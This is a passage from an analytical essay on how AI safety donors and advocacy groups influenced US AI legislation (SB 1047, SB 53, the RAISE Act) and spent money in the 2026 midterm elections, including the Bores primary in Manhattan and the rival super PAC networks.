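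PauseAI US shows what a little early money could do. Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants, gave $88,900 to Holly Elmore's campaign for a moratorium, and the international PauseAI received $20,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). By 2025 Elmore's organisation had held about a quarter as many meetings with policymakers as the Center for AI Policy, and volunteers had started local groups across the country. It wants a global treaty banning the development of superintelligence until people know how to control it, and no government had come close to agreeing. Green-Lowe found that proposing a ban to congressional staff usually brought blank stares and a quick end to the meeting. PauseAI's supporters would say that such reactions won't change unless somebody keeps proposing a ban.

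Not all the other new groups survived. The Campaign for AI Safety, which tried to raise public concern through marketing, merged into the Existential Risk Observatory in early 2024. But its organisers kept volunteering there, and donors lost less than they did when the Center's ten employees scattered.

### Who was behind the state bills

The most important successes came in state capitals. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and organising support. SB 1047, the 2024 bill on safety testing, had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

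Of the three groups in the coalition, only the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was new, and only as a legal entity. The Center for AI Safety, which dated from 2022, set it up in 2023 to do the lobbying that a charity could not, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a $600,000 advance grant to it that year. The Center itself drafted the original version of the bill. Encode began in 2020, when Sneha Revanur, then a high-school student, campaigned against a California plan to use algorithms in bail decisions. It took up the risks of advanced AI later. Economic Security California Action belonged to a national organisation founded in 2016 to promote guaranteed incomes. The coalition therefore combined AI specialists with people who had already run campaigns in the state.

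Within about a year of the Action Fund's grant, both houses of California's legislature had passed one of the most ambitious AI safety bills anywhere. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, deserves much of the credit, and Hollywood actors worried about AI replacing them also campaigned for it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill after technology companies opposed it and several of California's members of Congress urged him to reject it.

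Two of the three sponsors returned in 2025 for SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund. One of its founders, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then run the FTX Future Fund, and another, Thomas Woodside, had worked at the Center for AI Safety. They could also draw on the previous year's debate. The new bill dropped the threat of lawsuits over inadequate testing and focused on making companies disclose their safety practices, which Newsom's panel of experts had recommended. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it.

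It's hard to divide the credit for SB 53. Newsom had promised to work on a replacement after vetoing SB 1047, so he probably would have accepted some law on the subject even if the Secure AI Project had never existed. The sponsors contributed a text he could sign by September, while the panel's June report was still recent. The failed campaign for SB 1047 also helped, because the veto led him to appoint the panel.

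In New York, the Secure AI Project worked closely with the RAISE Act's two sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Legislators passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Bores had a computer science degree and had worked in the technology industry, so he needed less help than most legislators. Even so, the Secure AI Project, barely a year old, had contributed to the two main American laws on frontier AI with a 2025 grant about a third the size of the Center for AI Policy's annual budget.

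That grant shows how uncertain funders' judgements were. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the Secure AI Project $520,000 in advance through a fast procedure for urgent requests, but the fund's advisers later recommended only $383,000. They disagreed even more over Encode, for which the six advisers on the main panel recommended $12,000 and three on another panel recommended $504,000. The main panel may have left Encode to the others, but a group that depended on one panel could have received almost nothing.

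### The fight over the federal ban

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, blocking both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Center closed before the Senate voted on the bill. The government-relations specialist who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal had warned that the federal government would probably try something like this within a year, and that it was a bad time to lose an experienced team.

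Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode both campaigned against the ban. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, more than 260 state legislators, child-safety organisations and people in the music business also opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Despite the final margin, the result was still uncertain two days earlier. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, had agreed with Ted Cruz on a shorter ban with exceptions for such laws. She then withdrew from the deal, and support for the ban collapsed. Advocates who warned that the exceptions were too weak may have influenced her when one senator's position mattered a great deal. But the arguments that counted most with her concerned children and musicians, and groups worried about extinction had not created those interests. The new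 groups contributed staff who followed the text full-time and could quickly explain what a revised clause would do.

A coalition like this was possible only because the ban threatened so many different laws. Building one to support licensing frontier models would be much harder, because most of the coalition's members had no particular reason to want it.

### How long it took, and who made it possible

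The new groups that did well had experienced people from the beginning. Carson knew Congress, the Action Fund had an established organisation behind it, and the Secure AI Project's founders knew the funders, the technical arguments and the people who had worked on SB 1047. These advantages let a group take a serious part in legislation in about a year. The Center for AI Policy had to find its political staff after it launched, and took nineteen months to assemble the full team it wanted. The difference is roughly the length of a legislative session, enough to determine whether a group helps write a bill or only comments on it.

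Some of this experience came from earlier AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy had supported the Center for AI Safety and employed Beckstead. But much of it came from Carson's time in Congress and at the Pentagon, and from California campaigns about bail and incomes. Encode and Economic Security California Action are the clearest examples of groups with experience from outside AI safety funding, since both existed in 2022 without needing an AI safety donor. The early funders of AI policy research had therefore paid for some of the groundwork these campaigns used, but not for learning how to pass a state law.

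These groups still needed late money, because a donor who had spent everything in 2021 could not have paid for the Action Fund's first year or the Secure AI Project's staff. On the public record, the donor who did pay was usually Tallinn, who had given throughout. No donor who had held money back appears as the first backer of any of these groups. Dickens came closest, with his $30,000 for PauseAI US in 2024.

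Waiting past 2023 also gave donors more evidence about the new advocacy groups. In the summer of 2023, a donor could judge them only by their founders' plans, and the Center for AI Policy's plans were among the most concrete. By early 2025, the donor could have seen which groups had drafted a bill that passed a legislature, which had lost their founders, and which were starting again after the veto of SB 1047. But a donor who waited that long would have missed the whole campaign for SB 1047.

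## Late money in the 2026 elections

Donors who still had money in 2026 could spend far more on elections than they could have spent on the new advocacy groups. The Center for AI Policy spent about $2 million in total, while one super PAC spent more than seven times as much supporting a single losing candidate for Congress.

### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, favors light regulation of AI and one federal rulebook that would override state laws. The network raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Of that, $50 million came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. According to *AI Tried to Buy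 the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake built a huge fund, punished candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and supported friends in both parties. Leading the Future therefore had a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission.

Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads Public First. The network supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards, using Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4), according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections. The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because when one donor's money covers a nonprofit's staff and issue campaigns, more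 of the other donors' money can go toward candidates.

Both sides had commercial interests. Leading the Future's main donors run OpenAI or have invested in it. Anthropic would have to obey the rules that Public First wants, but it already follows many of the practices those rules would require, so complying would probably cost it less than it would cost some of its competitors. The company said it got involved because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily (quoted in WYSU, 2026).

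Several smaller groups also spent money to support AI regulation. Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, funded You Can Push Back. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on technology workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, run by Democratic campaigners, attacked candidates they saw as friendly to the AI industry.

### How many safety donors had waited

Public First's central super PAC had raised $4.9 million by 30 September 2026. Anthropic employees gave about $3.2 million of it, according to official filings compiled in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and a researcher, Peter Lofgren, gave almost as much. These donors appear to be late arrivals. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and its shares gained most of their value after ChatGPT's release, so few of its staff could have made gifts of this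 size in 2019. Some may have had savings from earlier jobs, which would not appear in the filings.

Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 to a super PAC. In Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, he said he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending and that Leading the Future had particularly motivated him. He may have had the money for years, but his reason for giving it arose only in 2025. Larsen's fortune came from cryptocurrency, and nothing on record suggests he had been keeping it for AI safety.

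Most of the money has no named donor. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, and according to Transformer, $15.4 million of that came directly from Public First Action, which does not have to disclose its donors. If Anthropic's restriction covered all its gifts, other donors supplied that $15.4 million. Some of them could have been waiting donors, though few could have saved the money in donor-advised funds, given the limits on where such funds can give. The public record therefore contains no confirmed waiting donor on the safety side, but the anonymous gifts are large enough to include money from several.

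People who worked at AI companies also gave directly to candidates. Campaigners call this "hard money", and the law caps how much each person may give. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations, worth over $880,000, by the end of March 2026. Donors gave more than $12,500 each on average, so there were about 70 of them. A candidate controls this money and can spend it on staff or organising, whereas a super PAC has to campaign separately.

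Saving to give more later is of little use for hard money, because contributions to a candidate are capped for everyone. A donor whose savings have grown tenfold can give a candidate no more than before. Raising more requires more donors, and years of fieldbuilding had helped create a community of people who cared about AI risk and could afford to give.

### The Bores race

More than two-fifths of the safety side's spending on federal candidates went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to defeat him.

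The two sides then drove up each other's spending. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores by 19 February 2026, and that Public First's Democratic arm responded with $450,000. By early June, Transformer had recorded $4.2 million against him and $5.5 million for him. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) put the final figures at about $8 million against and $19 million for. Jobs and Democracy PAC alone increased its spending from $3 million to $15 million in under three weeks. Its later advertisements probably had less effect than its first, since voters in one part of Manhattan can see only a limited number.

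Sledge's total is $21.3 million because he counts only the two main networks. Rogelberg's $27 million includes the smaller groups that supported Bores. Neither total includes the $10 million that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave in support of Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but adding Bloomberg's gift to the other side almost eliminates that advantage.

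Lasher had been the favourite, so Bores's defeat does not show that the attacks worked. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, argued that they had backfired. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode supports AI regulation, so Calvin had reason to see the race this way, but Leading the Future did not celebrate the result.

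The winner, Lasher, also favoured regulation. He promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores and said he would take his cues from neither company. Bores's supporters therefore had much less to gain from a Bores win, since he differed from Lasher mainly in knowing and caring more about AI. If their $15 million raised his chance of winning by 20 percentage points (an invented figure), they would have paid the equivalent of $75 million for one seat.

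Donors may also have been trying to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were signaling to legislators. Leading the Future wanted them to expect an attack if they regulated AI without consulting the industry, and Public First wanted them to expect help. On that view, the money spent supporting Bores could have been worthwhile even though he lost, if other legislators concluded they could sponsor a safety bill and survive politically.

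### What the published totals count

Published totals for the whole election range from $72 million to $250 million. Gage takes her total from Transformer's tracker, while *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a separate tracker run by the writer Molly White. The $250 million total, from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), includes cryptocurrency groups. Two other totals measure fundraising. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) adds up gifts, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports the amount Leading the Future says it raised.

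| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3M | Spending for or against federal candidates by AI super PACs on both sides, to 6 November | Gage |
| $79M | The same kind of spending, across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $250M | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together; cryptocurrency accounts for $170M | White |
| Over $180M | Gifts from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and nonprofits, including money not yet spent | Campaign Legal Center |
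| Over $140M | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April | Axios |

Subtracting cryptocurrency's $170 million from $250 million leaves $80 million for AI, which agrees with Stan's figure. The gap between $79 million and $72.3 million is harder to explain. Transformer follows a chosen list of committees, according to its *About This Tracker*, and Leading the Future set up another committee, Building the Future, only in the last weeks of the campaign. Specialists' estimates of the network's spending on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, range from $3.2 million to $5.2 million.

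The spending totals for federal races exclude state campaigns. AI groups also paid for advertisements in state races, mainly in eight states including California, Texas and Florida, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

Groups that wanted more regulation outspent the industry's side on federal candidates, $44.4 million to $27.9 million by Gage's total. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

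### The results in November

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and gained more than 40 House seats. The table is based on Gage's account of the races that mattered most to each group.

| Spender | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Three Republicans in competitive races | All lost |
| Public First | Four Democrats | All won |
| Public First | Five Republicans | Four lost |
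| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Ten candidates they opposed, nine of them Republicans | All ten lost |

Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Graham after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". The only winning Republican in the table whom Public First backed was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

Some of these defeats are less clear-cut than they look, because much of the money went to primaries. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout in her North Carolina primary and that Public First spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques in his Alabama primary. Both candidates won their primaries but lost in November, so the donors got the nominees they wanted without gaining a seat.

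Both networks had looked much more successful in the summer. Of Leading the Future's 28 candidates, 25 had won their primaries by July, one had lost, and two had primaries still to come, CNBC reported. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won.

### Whether the money changed the results

A donor can easily achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to White's analysis. The two AI networks also spent little where the outcome was in doubt. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, mostly close ones, but over two-fifths of that went to the Bores race.

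In the twelve races Gage names in the first three rows of the table, the national swing explains the results better than AI money does, though twelve selected races can't rule out an effect of money. A forecast of a Democratic win in every race would have been right in eleven, with Nebraska the exception. A forecast that candidates backed by the safety side would win and those backed by the industry would lose would have been right in eight. Public First backed both Democrats and Republicans, and the two groups did very differently.

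The perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together has the same problem. Nearly all their targets were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the swing.

Comparing spending with results can also make money look useless even if it wins some votes, because donors often spend most when their candidate is in trouble. In New York City's 2025 primary, for example, $26.6 million went to supporting Andrew Cuomo and opposing Zohran Mamdani, who won. Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) found that in most competitive races with heavy super PAC spending, the super PACs' candidate lost. The report did not estimate how many votes Cuomo would have received without the money.

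Voters were also angry about data centres for reasons that had little to do with either network. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The Nation (2025) reported that rising electricity bills had helped Democrats in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia a year earlier, before most of the AI money had been spent. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis which found that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In South Carolina, money from the industry may even have helped Andrews by giving her nickname for Graham some basis in fact.

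Estimates of how much AI moved votes depend on the question pollsters asked. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters in a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue. But in NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both results can be true, since a voter may care most about the cost of living and blame data centres for part of it. Hashim and colleagues thought no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI.

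### Opposing money and the price of influence

In 2023 no large election fund existed to punish politicians who wanted to regulate AI. Leading the Future is an example of countermobilisation, organised opposition that forms in response to a campaign's early success. Kovacevich traced the network directly to Anthropic's support for state laws, and doubted that any of this would have happened without that support. Public First then formed in response to Leading the Future. A good deal of the safety side's money in 2026 therefore went towards offsetting an opponent that its own earlier successes had helped to provoke.

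Opposing money lowers a campaign's chance of success, but its effect on the value of the next dollar is less obvious. A standard way to model a contest is to assume that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. If supporters spend S and opponents spend O, supporters win with probability

p = S / (S + O).

In the table, which uses invented numbers, supporters have already spent $4 million and are considering another million.

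| Opponents' spending | Chance of winning with $4M | Chance with $5M | Gain from the extra $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | 80% | 83.3% | 3.3 points |
| $4M | 50% | 55.6% | 5.6 points |
| $40M | 9.1% | 11.1% | 2.0 points |

Supporters are always worse off when opponents spend more. But an extra dollar has the most effect when the sides are evenly matched, so some opposition can make the money a donor saved for late in the race more useful. An extra dollar achieves less than it would with almost no opposition only when opponents are far ahead. The formula exaggerates the power of money because it leaves out party, incumbency and everything else that decided most races in 2026. It also treats all opposing money as effective, although the attacks on Bores may have helped him.

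It is clearer that taking part cost more. The $15 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent on Bores would have paid for nearly 29 grants like the $520,000 one that the Secure AI Project received in 2025. This comparison favours the earlier money, because the Secure AI Project is known to have succeeded while other small groups failed, and 29 more groups of the same quality probably did not exist. Still, the comparison gives little support to the view that giving to political committees does several times as much good as giving to lobbying groups, at least when the committee spends most of its money on one expensive primary.

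Leading the Future influenced politicians mainly through fear, which is hard to measure because a legislator who quietly decides not to sponsor a bill does not appear in any filing. Calvin argued in Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that the network entered the Bores race as a frightening force and left it looking much weaker. According to Stan, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If politicians agree, persuading them may cost less for a while. But Leading the Future has money left and says it will continue to 2028.

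The safety side may have made Republican support harder to win. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) found that by late October, groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Public First tried to work with both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. A federal safety law will still need Republican votes, including some from senators who have just watched supporters of regulation campaign against their colleagues.

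### What the late money owed to earlier advocacy

The election money depended a good deal on earlier work. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $18.5 million, 81 per cent of it to support Bores. Both networks cared about him mainly because of the RAISE Act, which set him apart from several other Democrats in his Manhattan primary who also said sensible things about technology. The Secure AI Project had worked closely with him on the bill.

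Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 with help from the groups that sponsored them, won a House seat in San Francisco. Gage counts him among Public First's winners, though the filings of its Democratic arm list no spending on his race. Anthropic employees gave directly to his campaign. Before Carson led Public First, he had built Americans for Responsible Innovation, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. Donors who arrived in 2026 therefore found candidates with records on AI safety and an experienced person to run the campaign.

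Bores and Wiener were already state legislators interested in the subject, and both might have run for Congress without any advocacy group. The other Democrats whom Public First helped to win in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania have no similar record of writing bills with safety groups. Their victories probably owed much more to ordinary Democratic politics.

Congress enacted no AI safety law between the elections and early December 2026. The new members take their seats in January, and donors will not know what their money achieved until those members have bills to vote on.
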